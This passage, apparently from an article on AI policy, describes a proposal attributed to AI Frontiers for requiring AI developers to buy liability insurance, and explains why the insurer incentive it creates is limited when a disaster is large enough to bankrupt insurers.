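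AI Frontiers instead favours a law requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would then risk their own capital on their assessment of a model. An insurer that underestimated a danger would have to pay the claims even if all its rivals had made the same mistake, so it would have less to gain from sharing the blame. This protection is limited because an insurer can't lose more than it owns, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt careful and careless insurers alike.
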